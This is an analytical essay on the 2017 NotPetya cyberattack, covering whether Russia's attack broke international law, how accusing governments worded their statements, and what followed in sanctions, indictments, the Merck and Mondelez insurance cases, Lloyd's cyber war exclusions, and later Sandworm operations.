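For NotPetya, the argument's weakest premise is that the accusers judged a rule to have been broken. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that only Estonia and, later, the European Union mentioned international law directly. The accusers' statements confirm this, and a close reading of them gives the argument even less support.

Estonia's foreign minister called on Russia to comply with international law, which implies that Russia had not been doing so. When the EU's ministers condemned the attack in April 2018, they noted that international law applies in cyberspace and cited the UN experts' reports of 2013 and 2015. They did not name Russia or say that NotPetya had broken international law. Of the thirteen governments, only Estonia came near to alleging a breach, and it had relied on Britain for the identity of the attacker.

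Britain's text is harder to classify. It never mentions international law, but Lord Ahmad said the attack "showed a continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". The lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany found no explicit reference to infringements of sovereignty in the NotPetya statements, but they quoted Britain's defence secretary, not the Foreign Office. Lord Ahmad's phrase is at least a partial exception. However, "disregard" is vaguer than "violation", and "continued" suggests he meant Russia's whole treatment of Ukraine, including the seizure of Crimea, which Britain considered illegal.

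The other accusers described harm. In the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*, the minister condemned behaviour that "posed grave risks to the global economy" and to people's safety and welfare. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". The law of armed conflict prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are those that do not distinguish military targets from civilian ones. But the White House did not invoke that law, and Britain used "indiscriminate" to explain why the malware had spread beyond Ukraine.

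Condemning an attack, even strongly, does not by itself imply that it was illegal. Governments condemn plenty of lawful conduct, and since 2015 the UN cyber norms have given them a vocabulary for doing so without making a legal claim. A more promising argument that NotPetya was illegal is that the accusers had no need to name a rule, because the attack was so destructive that it must have broken one on any view of the law.

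### The rules NotPetya may have broken

Lawyers began to examine whether NotPetya breached international law before any Western government had named a culprit. *The NotPetya cyber operation as a case study of international law* (Schmitt and Biller, 2017) appeared two weeks after the attack, co-written by Schmitt, who had edited the Tallinn Manual. The five main rules that NotPetya may have breached differ in what a victim may do about a breach.

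| Rule | What it forbids | What a breach allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Causing certain harm on another state's territory, or interfering with its governmental functions | Countermeasures |
| Non-intervention | Coercing a state on matters it may decide freely | Countermeasures |
| Use of force | Operations comparable to physical force in scale and effects | Countermeasures; self-defence if the operation is also an armed attack |
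| Law of armed conflict | Attacking civilians or civilian objects during a conflict | Claims for reparation; trials of individuals for serious violations |
| UN norm on critical infrastructure | Intentionally damaging infrastructure contrary to international law | Protest and other measures that are lawful anyway |

Sovereignty is the most natural candidate for the rule breached. Schmitt explains in *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020) that the Manual's experts saw two ways a remote operation could violate it. One is to cause physical damage, injury or a "relatively permanent" loss of function in computers or anything that depends on them. The other is to interfere with or usurp an inherently governmental function, which requires no physical effect.

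The case for a relatively permanent loss is good but not conclusive. Maersk's 45,000 PCs worked again after the company reinstalled their systems, so the malware had not destroyed the hardware. The experts disagreed on whether destroying data is enough when the equipment can be made to work again. According to ICDS, Schmitt himself thinks that destroying or altering data does violate sovereignty. If he is right, Russia violated the sovereignty of Ukraine and the other countries that the malware hit.

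Ukraine can also claim interference with its governmental functions, because the attack disabled ministries' computers and came through software used for tax reporting. Denmark could not easily make the same argument, because running Maersk's container terminals is not a function of the Danish government.

In May 2018, three months after accusing Russia, Britain rejected the basis of all these claims. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that rules such as non-intervention and the ban on force derive from the principle of sovereignty, but that sovereignty is not itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. On this view, an operation that wiped every computer in a ministry would be lawful unless it broke one of those rules.

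Schmitt replies that this contradicts decades of practice by states and international organisations, and judgments of the International Court of Justice and national courts. France and the Netherlands sided with him in 2019. Official American opinion has varied. A 1999 Pentagon legal assessment suggested that an unauthorised electronic intrusion might well come to count as a violation of the victim's sovereignty, but a January 2017 memorandum by the department's general counsel is hard to reconcile with it.

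This disagreement makes it hard to read Lord Ahmad's phrase "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" as a legal allegation, because the phrase does not describe a breach under the view Britain announced in May. Ministers may have settled on that view only after February, but governments seldom reach such positions quickly. The Netherlands supported the NotPetya accusation and regards sovereignty as a binding rule. The two governments could agree about what Russia had done and still disagree about whether this rule exists.

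Britain would have to rely on another rule, most obviously non-intervention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* the International Court of Justice held that intervention is wrongful when it coerces a state over choices it may make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. In NotPetya's ransom note, the attackers demanded $300 from computer owners but nothing from the Ukrainian government. The White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, but an attack can destabilise a state without pushing it towards any particular decision.

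A reasonable answer is that an attack without a demand can still add to the pressure of a wider campaign. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces and turning towards the West, and hackers from the same group had already cut off electricity in parts of the country. Britain made this argument easier in 2022, when Wright's successor Suella Braverman took a broad view of coercion that could cover operations disrupting medical care or a country's economic stability.

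The rule against coercive intervention does not help countries that NotPetya reached only by spreading beyond Ukraine, because nobody has suggested that Russia wiped Maersk's computers to change Danish policy. If Britain is right that sovereignty is not a separate rule that a cyber operation can breach, Russia probably did not violate the legal rights of most of the accusing states, including Britain, despite the great damage they suffered, unless NotPetya was a use of force.

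It is difficult to argue that NotPetya was a use of force. The Manual compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of physical force. ICDS reports that NotPetya disabled a tenth of Ukraine's computers and cost the country about half a per cent of its GDP, a large loss for a one-day attack. But there were no confirmed deaths and little or no physical destruction. The Manual's experts disagreed about whether even Stuxnet, the program that physically wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was an armed attack. The Netherlands has since said that it does not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial or economic effects as force, which is about as far as any government has gone.

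Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp note that scholars discussed the use of force in connection with NotPetya but that governments did not invoke it. Denmark's defence minister came closest when he said the attack should be compared with a military one. Governments had good reason for caution, since one that accused a nuclear power of using force could expect to be asked how it would respond.

Russia and Ukraine were arguably already at war, so the law of armed conflict can be applied to NotPetya without deciding whether it started a conflict. Schmitt and Biller considered whether its targets were legitimate. According to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, they accepted that power companies and airports sometimes serve the military, but saw no evidence that hitting them offered any military advantage in this case. Banks, media organisations and civilian health networks would only rarely be lawful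 targets.

The headline of that report called NotPetya a likely war crime, but the reasoning depends on an assumption Schmitt and Biller made for the sake of analysis, that the operation was an "attack" in the legal sense. Biller told CyberScoop that death or injury would certainly qualify, but that lawyers disagree about a permanent loss of function and even more about a temporary one. So the sovereignty and war-crimes arguments both depend on how the law treats a computer that works again after someone reinstalls all its software.

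ICDS thought Russia had clearly violated the UN norm on critical infrastructure, which appeared in a report that Russia's own special envoy on information security, Andrei Krutskikh, had contributed to. But read literally, the norm covers only damage that is contrary to a state's obligations under international law, so Russia violated it only if NotPetya also broke a rule of international law. In practice, governments tend to use the norm more loosely, as a promise to leave power grids and hospitals alone.

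NotPetya was therefore probably unlawful toward Ukraine, either as a violation of sovereignty or, if sovereignty is not a rule, as a form of intervention. For the other affected states, the case for illegality depends almost entirely on whether sovereignty is a rule. The reply that NotPetya must have broken some rule is thus fairly persuasive for Ukraine but much less so for the others. The accusing states announced only that Russia had done it. They could also have announced that NotPetya was illegal without agreeing on why, as judges on the same court sometimes agree on a result for different reasons.

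A government that acts on a breach without naming it also runs a practical risk, which *Taming the Lawless Void* illustrates with a hypothetical. One state carries out an operation that it believes is lawful. The target has a lower threshold for what counts as a breach, so it disables some of the first state's computers as a countermeasure. The first state sees this as the first unlawful act and retaliates. Each state has judged for itself, as the law permits, and the conflict gets worse.

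### Why governments leave the law out

NotPetya was not unusual in this respect. Efrony and Shany examined eleven cyber operations from after the first edition of the Tallinn Manual appeared in 2013, to see whether states used its rules. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that states showed "uneven interest" in making the law more certain.

In one case, the United States charged seven Iranians in 2016 over attacks that overwhelmed the websites of American banks and over an intrusion at a dam in New York State. The attorney general promised not to let anyone sabotage American financial institutions, and the head of the FBI said that calling out individuals and nations would "change behavior". Both spoke in terms of crime and deterrence, although the prosecutors tied the hackers to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and so had the beginnings of a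 case against Iran under international law.

Efrony and Shany also thought that the growing need for coordinated responses might make states more favourable to the Manual. That is plausible, since allies who want to act together could benefit from a shared legal basis. But NotPetya, the largest coordinated attribution up to that point, gives the idea little support. Allies who disagree about the law can more easily agree on a joint accusation if it leaves the law out.

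*An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) lists several explanations for the silence. Rules written for physical conflict may fit cyber operations badly, especially those that disrupt civilian life or destroy data without causing physical damage. Victims may be embarrassed, may not want to reveal their capabilities and weaknesses, or may fear public pressure to retaliate. Governments may also hesitate to commit to one reading of a rule, and some believe legal constraints would make it harder for them to deter attackers.

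Not all of these explanations fit NotPetya. Embarrassment cannot explain much, because Maersk, Merck and FedEx had already told their investors what the attack had cost them. Fear of pressure to retaliate could explain why nobody spoke of force or armed attack, but not why so few governments said even that international law applies online. Reluctance to commit to one reading of the law fits much better, at least for Britain, which was about to deny that sovereignty was a rule at all.

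Schmitt traces this reluctance to a conflict of interests inside governments. Any rule of customary law that restrains Russia's hackers will also restrain everyone else's. The agencies that defend a country's networks may want a clear rule, while those that break into foreign networks want to keep their freedom, and neither knows which techniques will matter in ten years. Vague law lets a government decide case by case whether an opponent has broken it. But Schmitt thinks uncertainty about sovereignty and intervention also "hobbled" the United States' response to Russian interference in its 2016 election.

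Shany and Schmitt suggest as a further reason that no credible international body exists to confirm the facts behind a legal claim. This explains little about NotPetya. The White House stated as fact that the Russian military was responsible, so doubt about the facts cannot have stopped it from adding that the attack was illegal. Such a body might have helped to persuade other countries, but the leading accusers may not have thought they needed one. Discussions at workshops that Shany and Schmitt organised suggested that states with strong cyber capabilities believe they can hold attackers to account with their own expertise, alliances and sanctions. Weaker states were more interested in outside help.

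Powerful accusers may have seen little need for legal findings. Sanctions, indictments and expulsions do not require a breach of international law by Russia, so a government that planned nothing stronger gained little by proving one.

### Later accusations that did allege illegality

In October 2018, eight months after the NotPetya statements, Britain called a series of GRU operations a flagrant violation of international law. One of them was BadRabbit, a program that had disrupted the Kyiv metro and Odesa's airport in October 2017. According to Kaspersky, it came from the same hackers as NotPetya. BadRabbit did far less damage than NotPetya, so the severity of the harm cannot explain why Britain alleged illegality for BadRabbit but not for NotPetya.

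This accusation satisfies the premise that the NotPetya attribution did not, but only in a general way. Britain did not say which rule each operation had broken, and the operations had little in common. They included the theft of emails from an American political party and an attack on the World Anti-Doping Agency, which is not a state. Since Britain had denied in May that sovereignty was a rule, for at least some of the operations it was presumably relying on the rule against intervention or some other rule. Other governments could repeat the phrase but could not work out from it which operations had been illegal or why.

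States used more specific language about the October 2019 attack on Georgian websites, although it did less harm than NotPetya. In the joint accusation of February 2020, Georgia said the attack had infringed its sovereignty, and Britain called it an attempt to undermine that sovereignty. Under the Manual's test, defacing websites is a much weaker case than NotPetya, since a defaced page is usually easy to restore. Attacking government sites, however, might count as interference with governmental functions. Britain's wording was again compatible with its own position, because a state can try to undermine another's sovereignty without breaking a rule about sovereignty.

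Since then, many accusers have appealed to the UN cyber norms. In April 2025 France blamed the GRU's hackers for attacks on French organisations and said the attacks were contrary to UN norms that Russia had accepted. NATO also appealed to agreed norms in its July 2026 statement. Ukraine's mission had an obvious reason to read that statement as identifying violations of international law, because only such violations would entitle Ukraine to compensation.

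Governments have therefore become more willing to say that an operation broke some standard, but they have remained vague about whether the standard is binding. Schmitt wrote in 2020 that states had "seldom" condemned each other's cyber operations as violations of international law. That has changed little in the cases since then.

### Accusations as a way of making rules

Such accusations may still have legal effects, even if they cannot establish that an earlier attack broke a rule. Finnemore and Hollis (2020) observe in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* that governments name more and more cyber attackers without obviously shaming them. The accused states deny everything or decline to comment, and carry on. Because the accusers don't invoke international law, they also make it look weak or even irrelevant.

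According to Eichensehr's review in Jotwell, the article explains this by arguing that shaming assumes a norm already exists. A government accused of torture denies the facts or argues that the norm does not cover them, rather than defending torture. The rules for cyberspace are less settled, and groups of countries understand them differently, so an accuser cannot count on the audience to agree that the conduct was wrong.

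Finnemore and Hollis suggest that an accusation can instead be an "opening bid" for a norm. The accuser describes some conduct, explains why it is bad and implies that nobody should do it. Others accept this, reject it or accept it only in some situations, and a norm may emerge from their responses over time. If accusations persist and spread, states may eventually take them as evidence of *opinio juris*, the sense of legal obligation that customary law requires.

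Finnemore and Hollis prefer the word "accusation" to "attribution" because it covers the claim that something bad happened as well as the claim about who did it. They even count statements that name no one as accusations. Eichensehr objects that an accusation must accuse somebody, and in ordinary English she is right. But the EU's conclusions of April 2018 closely match their usage, since the ministers condemned NotPetya and recalled the applicable law without naming a culprit. Britain had blamed Russia in February without mentioning the law.

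Schmitt is much more doubtful that custom will develop in this way. States conceal most of their cyber operations, and practice that others cannot see does not count towards a customary rule. They also rarely say what they believe the law requires. He expects them to focus on interpreting existing rules, because a government that stays silent lets its rivals set the interpretation.

The disagreement is over whether an accusation that never mentions law can count as evidence of what a state believes the law to be. It probably cannot do so by itself. A state that chooses to call an attack "reckless" rather than "unlawful" may be showing that it does not think the attack was unlawful, or at least that it does not want a rule against it. If repeated often enough, such statements could even weaken the case for a rule. They are better evidence when the same governments also publish their views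 on the law, as Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia have done, because others can then read the two together.

Russia denied releasing NotPetya and did not claim a right to wipe other countries' computers. According to Finnemore and Hollis, states behave this way when a norm already exists. But states also deny spying, which international law hardly prohibits, so the denial is only slight evidence that Russia considers such attacks illegal.

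Timing is also a problem for anyone who wants accusations both to create a rule and to prove that someone broke it. Under the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, an act is a breach only if the obligation bound the state when the act took place. If the statements of February 2018 were an initial proposal for a new rule against destructive malware, that rule did not bind Russia in June 2017. The accusers could avoid this problem by presenting their claim as an interpretation of an existing rule, such as sovereignty or non-intervention, but they would then have to say which one.

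## What courts, insurers and sanctions authorities did with the attribution, and whether Russian conduct changed

The US Treasury was the first authority to act on the accusation. On 15 March 2018, a month after the White House statement, it sanctioned the GRU, citing NotPetya as one reason. The EU followed in July 2020, and American prosecutors charged six GRU officers that October. Meanwhile, Merck and Mondelez were suing insurers that had refused to pay on the grounds that NotPetya was a hostile act by a government. The legal tests for these decisions and lawsuits differed in how much proof they required about who released NotPetya.

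### Sanctions in Washington and Brussels

In *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on five organisations and 19 people, most of whom had nothing to do with NotPetya. Three of the organisations and 13 of the people belonged to or supported the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on social media. The Treasury included NotPetya among its reasons for listing the GRU. It wrote that the Russian military was "directly responsible" for the attack and cited the American and British statements of 15 February, but added no evidence.

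The sanctions on the GRU would have had a legal basis even if the NotPetya attribution had been wrong. In its formal notice, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2018), gave the legal ground that the GRU had knowingly engaged in "significant activities undermining cybersecurity" on Russia's behalf. OFAC did not mention NotPetya there. The GRU's interference in the 2016 election, which the Treasury also described, would have met this test by itself.

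The sanctions also changed very little. They froze property under American jurisdiction and barred Americans from doing business with those listed, but the United States had already sanctioned the GRU in December 2016, along with four of the six officers it now listed as acting for the service. The other two, Sergei Afanasyev and Grigoriy Molchanov, were senior officials, and the Treasury did not allege that either had worked on NotPetya. The White House had promised "international consequences", but at first the GRU faced only a second listing and sanctions on two more of its officers.

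The EU took more than two years longer. Its foreign ministers had approved a framework for diplomatic responses to cyberattacks, known as the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, on 19 June 2017, eight days before NotPetya, and the attack became an early test of it. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp mistakenly write that the EU created the framework in the aftermath of the attack. In May 2019 the EU gave itself the legal power to sanction people and organisations for cyberattacks.

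The EU first used its power to impose cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020. Those it listed included the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, also known as Unit 74455. To list the unit, the EU had to conclude that it was responsible for an attack with a significant effect that threatened the EU or its members from outside or, in some circumstances, threatened another country. In a short published paragraph, the EU stated that Sandworm had carried out NotPetya and that the unit took an active part in Sandworm's work. It thus linked the attack to Sandworm and Sandworm to the Russian state, as a case against Russia requires, but published no evidence for either link.

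Anyone on an EU sanctions list can ask the EU's courts to annul the listing, and the governments must then show that it has a sufficiently solid factual basis. In principle, that makes a listing easier to challenge than a press statement. The courts do not seem to have ruled on the NotPetya evidence.

The May 2019 decision also states that sanctioning someone for a cyberattack does not amount to attributing the attack to a foreign state, which remains a political decision for each government. The EU therefore froze the assets of a Russian military unit without officially holding Russia responsible. This distinction is hard to defend legally, because a military unit is an organ of the state and its acts are the state's acts. But it made agreement easier, because governments that didn't want to accuse Russia could still vote for sanctions on one of its units.

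### The indictment of six officers

An American indictment requires more evidence than a sanctions listing. Prosecutors must show a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears only their side, that there is probable cause to believe each defendant committed a crime. A grand jury in Pittsburgh returned a 50-page indictment on 15 October 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* (2020).

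The indictment was also much more specific about individuals than the White House had been 32 months earlier, in February 2018, when it blamed "the Russian military". According to the US Department of Justice, four of the six officers, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, developed components of NotPetya. The other two allegedly worked on different operations, such as sending deceptive emails to Emmanuel Macron's party in France and to a Georgian media company. All six face every charge because the prosecutors treat the operations as one conspiracy.

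The prosecutors did not rely on the February statements. The US attorney in Pittsburgh said his office had worked on the case for more than two years. The Justice Department thanked the authorities of Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea and New Zealand, along with Britain's intelligence services, for their help, but did not say which of them had helped with NotPetya.

A trial would test this evidence properly, but one is unlikely because Russia does not extradite its citizens and none of the six is known to have been arrested. In April 2022 the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about them. The charges had a more immediate use in diplomacy. In SC Media's *US indicts six Russian officers for NotPetya, Ukrainian blackouts, other attacks*, an American official called the allegations "a useful lens" for evaluating an offer Russia had just made to reset relations with the United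 States on cybersecurity.

### Merck and Mondelez against their insurers

Merck had "all risks" property insurance, which covers any physical loss that the policy does not exclude. Its policies counted corrupted data and software as physical damage and covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. But they excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

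The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, sets out the history of the claim in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. They first expressly raised the exclusion in March 2018, so the government statements of February may well have encouraged them. They hired a consultant, Kroll Cyber Security, rather than depend on those statements, and Kroll concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia were "very likely" behind the attack. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and a White House statement that cited no evidence would have been little help in court.

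Merck disputed the attribution, but the trial court never ruled on it. In December 2021 the court held that the war exclusion would not apply even if the attribution was correct. Insurers knew that states carried out cyberattacks but had kept nearly the same wording for many years, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only "traditional forms of warfare".

Eight insurers appealed, with about $699 million at stake. They argued that "hostile" covers any act by a government that shows ill will or a desire to harm. On 1 May 2023 the appeal judges rejected this and held that the exclusion requires military action. They said that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that earlier courts had applied similar wording only to losses clearly connected with war. In one case, a flare dropped by an aircraft during the Vietnam War drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it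 down. The court treated this as a hostile act because the flare was part of a military operation. In another, two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided through bad navigation. The court held that this was not a loss from warlike operations, even though the ships were in a convoy only because of the war.

The judges thought NotPetya was too remote from any military objective for the exclusion to apply. They added that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting company, whether "a private actor" or a government had instigated it. In a footnote, they confirmed that the trial court "did not need to reach" the question of attribution.

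Their description of the attack is open to challenge. They called NotPetya "non-military" and placed it outside the context of any armed conflict, but the White House had said that the Russian military launched it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, where Russian-backed forces were fighting at the time. If that is true, the attack had a fairly strong connection to a war. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's critique of the trial ruling, objects that the court read an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare into the policy and ignored the word "hostile". The complaint is reasonable, since "hostile" presumably adds something to "warlike". But New Jersey courts resolve real ambiguity in the customer's favour, so Merck's reading only had to be reasonable, even if it was not the better one.

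The accusing governments' silence about the law may have helped Merck slightly. A group of law professors and former government lawyers told the appeal court that the United States had been careful not to extend the legal meaning of war and hostilities to malicious cyber activity. None of the accusing governments had called NotPetya an armed attack, which was consistent with this argument, but the judges based their decision on the policy's wording and history. One member of the group later warned in *International Law and Insurance Litigation*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, that interpretations adopted for insurance purposes should not "spill over" into other areas of law.

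New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the case but never decided it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, so the appeal ruling stands (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024).

Mondelez had settled its own case more than a year earlier, before any court had ruled on the exclusion. Its insurer, Zurich American, had refused a claim of about $100 million under a similar exclusion, after NotPetya disabled 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. Wood (2022) reported in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* that the companies settled on 27 October, the day the two-week Illinois trial was due to end. They kept the terms secret. The jury was to decide whether the exclusion applied, and might have had to decide whether Russia was responsible.

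The New Jersey courts resolved Merck's insurance dispute, worth nearly $700 million, without deciding who had released NotPetya. The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* wrongly implies that a court cast doubt on the attribution by saying that Merck won because NotPetya did not count as an official state action.

### Insurance clauses that refer to government attribution

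On 25 November 2021, eleven days before the trial court ruled for Merck, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, issued four model exclusion clauses for cyber policies. The broadest, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, excludes any loss from a "cyber operation", meaning the use of a computer by or for a state to disrupt or destroy information in another state. Merck's winning argument, that the attack was not military, would not work against this clause, because the insurer only has to prove that a state was behind the attack.

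The clause sets out how the parties are to decide this:

1. The "primary but not exclusive factor" is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is located blames another state, or someone acting for it.
2. Until that government does so, the insurer may draw a reasonable inference of its own, and it pays nothing in the meantime.
3. If the government takes unreasonably long, makes no attribution or declares that it cannot make one, the insurer must prove the attribution with other evidence.

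The clause thus made a government's statement evidence under a private contract, though not conclusive evidence. This is about as close as anyone has come to treating public attribution as a finding. But the statement is used only to establish who was responsible, and whether the attack broke international law does not affect the claim.

Merck did not have this clause, but applying it to Merck's losses shows how it would work. The White House statement would have covered the company's American computers, so the insurers would have had a strong case for refusing to pay. Merck would have waited from June 2017 to February 2018 without receiving anything, unless the delay counted as unreasonable. For any computers in Italy or Germany, whose governments do not appear on any list of accusers, the insurers would have had to prove Russia's responsibility themselves. The parties would have argued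 over computers in Canada, because the Canadian agency blamed only "actors in Russia". For computers in New Zealand, they could have disputed whether a government that repeats its partners' attribution has made an attribution itself.

Under these terms, the number of governments blaming Russia hardly matters, because the clause gives priority to attribution by the government of the country where the computer was located. It also gives governments a new reason to stay silent, since their own companies could lose insurance coverage if they attribute an attack.

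The fourth model, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, is more favourable to customers. It excludes operations that seriously impair a state's essential services or defence, but not their effects on "bystanding" computers in countries that were not impaired in this way. Under that rule, an insurer could refuse to pay for Ukrainian losses from NotPetya but would probably have to pay for Maersk's in Denmark. But this exception doesn't cover operations carried out in the course of a war, so an insurer could argue that NotPetya was part of the war in eastern Ukraine and refuse to pay for losses anywhere.

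In August 2022, Lloyd's issued a bulletin requiring exclusions of this general kind in stand-alone cyber policies. Insurers could write their own clauses if they met its requirements, and many did. By May 2024, when its chief underwriting officer reviewed the results in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), Lloyd's was sorting the clauses into seven types. It had decided to stop allowing one type from January 2025, which covered losses outside the warring countries from cyberattacks in a conventional war. Insurers wanting to offer that cover would have to sell it separately.

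In 2023 the association also changed the wording on attribution, issuing each model in two new versions. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains that under one version the insurer and the customer determine attribution from the "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them. This may include an official attribution by the government of the country where the computer is located, but that is no longer the primary factor. The other version leaves attribution out. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list of approved wordings, warns insurers who use this version that they must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to deal with attribution. Several insurers' own clauses carry the same warning.

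Not everyone moved in this direction. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) lets the reinsurer rely on a reasonable inference where the affected state has not made an attribution, and requires it to prove its case if none comes. But the association's own model clauses first gave priority to one government's attribution, then either treated it as one piece of evidence among others or did not mention it. Insurers have a large financial interest in establishing quickly and cheaply who carried out an attack, so their reduced reliance on government statements within two years suggests that such statements are hard to use for this purpose.

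### What Sandworm did after February 2018

Sandworm kept operating after the public attribution. The American indictment covers operations up to October 2019, and governments and security companies have since linked many more to the group. The table lists the better-documented ones and the organisations that attributed them to Sandworm.

| Date | Operation | Who linked it to Sandworm |
|---|---|---|
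| April 2018 | Deceptive emails to investigators of the Novichok poisoning in Britain | US Department of Justice |
| 2018–2019 | Attacks on a Georgian media company, parliament and thousands of websites | US Department of Justice; Britain and others for the websites |
| From August 2019 | Break-ins to email servers | US National Security Agency |
| 2019–2022 | Cyclops Blink, a network of hijacked firewalls and routers | British and American agencies |
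| April 2022 | Failed attempt to cut off electricity in Ukraine | ESET; Ukrainian government |
| October 2022 | Power cut in Ukraine during missile strikes | Mandiant |
| October 2022 | Malware that encrypted transport companies' data in Ukraine and Poland | Microsoft |
| December 2023 | Destruction of systems at Kyivstar, a mobile network with about 24 million customers | Ukrainian security service |
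| March 2024 | Planned sabotage of about 20 energy, water and heating suppliers in Ukraine | Ukrainian government |
| 2025 | Data-wiping attacks on Ukrainian government, energy, transport and grain organisations | ESET |

In the April 2022 attempt, the hackers used a new version of Industroyer, a program for sabotaging power grids. American prosecutors had described Industroyer in the indictment eighteen months earlier, but this public exposure had not persuaded the hackers to abandon it.

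The December 2025 attack on Poland's grid may not belong in the table. ESET linked the destructive program to Sandworm with medium confidence, while Poland's cyber response team connected the attack to a different group. In July 2026 Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, a separate service from the GRU. If they are right, counting the attack against Sandworm would make the GRU's record look worse than it is.

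There are two pieces of evidence that Russian conduct changed. First, in the four years after February 2018, Sandworm is not known to have caused another blackout or released anything as destructive as NotPetya. Most of its known work was espionage, preparation or defacement. Second, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers again wiped computers on a large scale but mostly kept the damage inside Ukraine. In June 2022, Microsoft observed that they had been careful to confine their destructive programs to particular networks there.

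Both facts are compatible with deterrence, but neither is strong evidence for it. The fighting in eastern Ukraine was less intense before 2022, so Russia may have had less reason for destructive attacks. Once the invasion began, it had an obvious motive to avoid wrecking companies in NATO countries, regardless of the NotPetya attribution. The GRU may also have become more cautious after NotPetya spread to the Russian oil company Rosneft.

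Very rare events are also a poor basis for conclusions. Suppose that, with no deterrence at all, an attack on the scale of NotPetya would happen on average once every ten years. If such attacks come at random, the chance of seeing none over a given period is:

chance of none = e^(−years ÷ 10)

If attacks like NotPetya happened once every ten years on average, there would be a 43 per cent chance of seeing none in the eight and a half years since February 2018. If they happened once every five years, the chance would still be 18 per cent. The absence of a second NotPetya would therefore not be surprising even if the accusation had achieved nothing.

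### Whether public attribution reduces attacks

There is little statistical evidence about government accusations in particular. The Columbia University study, one of the few attempts to compare cases, covered only nine hacking groups. It found that exposure made them pause but did not deter them.

Public attribution seems to have worked against China. FireEye counted network break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China, and reported in June 2016 that they had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. During the period it studied, Mandiant exposed the Chinese military group APT1, the United States charged five Chinese officers, and President Obama threatened sanctions and reached an agreement with President Xi on the theft of business secrets.

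But the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have disrupted officers hacking for private profit. And FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. The Cipher Brief suggested in February 2018 that public shaming might only have made Chinese hackers more covert. The December 2018 accusation against APT10 again concerned the theft of business information, so any effect on Chinese espionage was incomplete or temporary.

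Kello's *Cyber legalism* (2021) is more pessimistic about Western policy in general. Sanctions and indictments, he writes, "have not significantly diminished the intensity of offensive action". He bases this on a series of cases, not a statistical test. One of his main examples is SolarWinds, which came after years of American sanctions and charges against Russian hackers. SolarWinds shows that Russia in general was undeterred, but it is weaker evidence about NotPetya because it was espionage by a different agency, and a government could plausibly be deterred from destroying foreign computers while continuing to spy through them.

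Kello blames weak punishments. He thinks Western governments rely too much on international law, which gives them few grounds for a strong response to attacks that fall short of war, and he wants them to hurt attackers' material interests instead. The Cipher Brief's columnist had similarly warned that naming Russia without real sanctions would do more harm than good, because it would signal that the next attack would also meet with "a strongly worded memo". The measures of March 2018 fell short of the severe sanctions the columnist had in mind. But cases of mild punishment can't show that harsher punishment would have worked, and Russia's conduct since 2022, under far heavier sanctions for the invasion, gives little reason to be confident that it would have.

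A better study would have to compare attackers whom governments named with similar ones whom they did not. Suppose a named group carried out eight attacks in the year before the accusation and four in the year after. Naming seems to have halved the number. If an unnamed group went from eight to five over the same period, however, most of the fall would probably have happened anyway, and naming could take credit for only one attack fewer:

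(4 − 8) − (5 − 8) = −1

Such comparisons are difficult. Governments tend to name a group after an unusually bad attack, and the following year is likely to be more ordinary even if nobody does anything. Once a group is famous, researchers look harder for it and find more of its work, which can make naming seem to increase attacks. Groups that states never name are also likely to be less active or to work for friendlier governments.

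The effect of the accusations is also hard to separate from that of other measures. A month after the NotPetya statements, Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian officials over the Novichok poisoning, which they also blamed on Russia, and the Treasury imposed its sanctions. If Sandworm was more restrained in the following years, nobody outside the GRU could say which of these measures had caused it. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then changed Russia's aims so much that comparing its conduct before and after reveals little about the effect of the 2018 statements.

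### Warnings and alliances

Defenders of public attribution can reply that deterrence was never its only purpose. Naming an attacker can also help victims, though the Cyclops Blink case suggests that this help is limited. In February 2022 British and American agencies published a technical description of this malware and attributed it to Sandworm, while the maker of most of the infected firewalls released tools to find and remove it. Some owners acted, but most of the devices were still infected by the middle of March, according to the US Department of Justice. The FBI then obtained a court's permission to remove the malware from the devices that controlled the network of infected machines.

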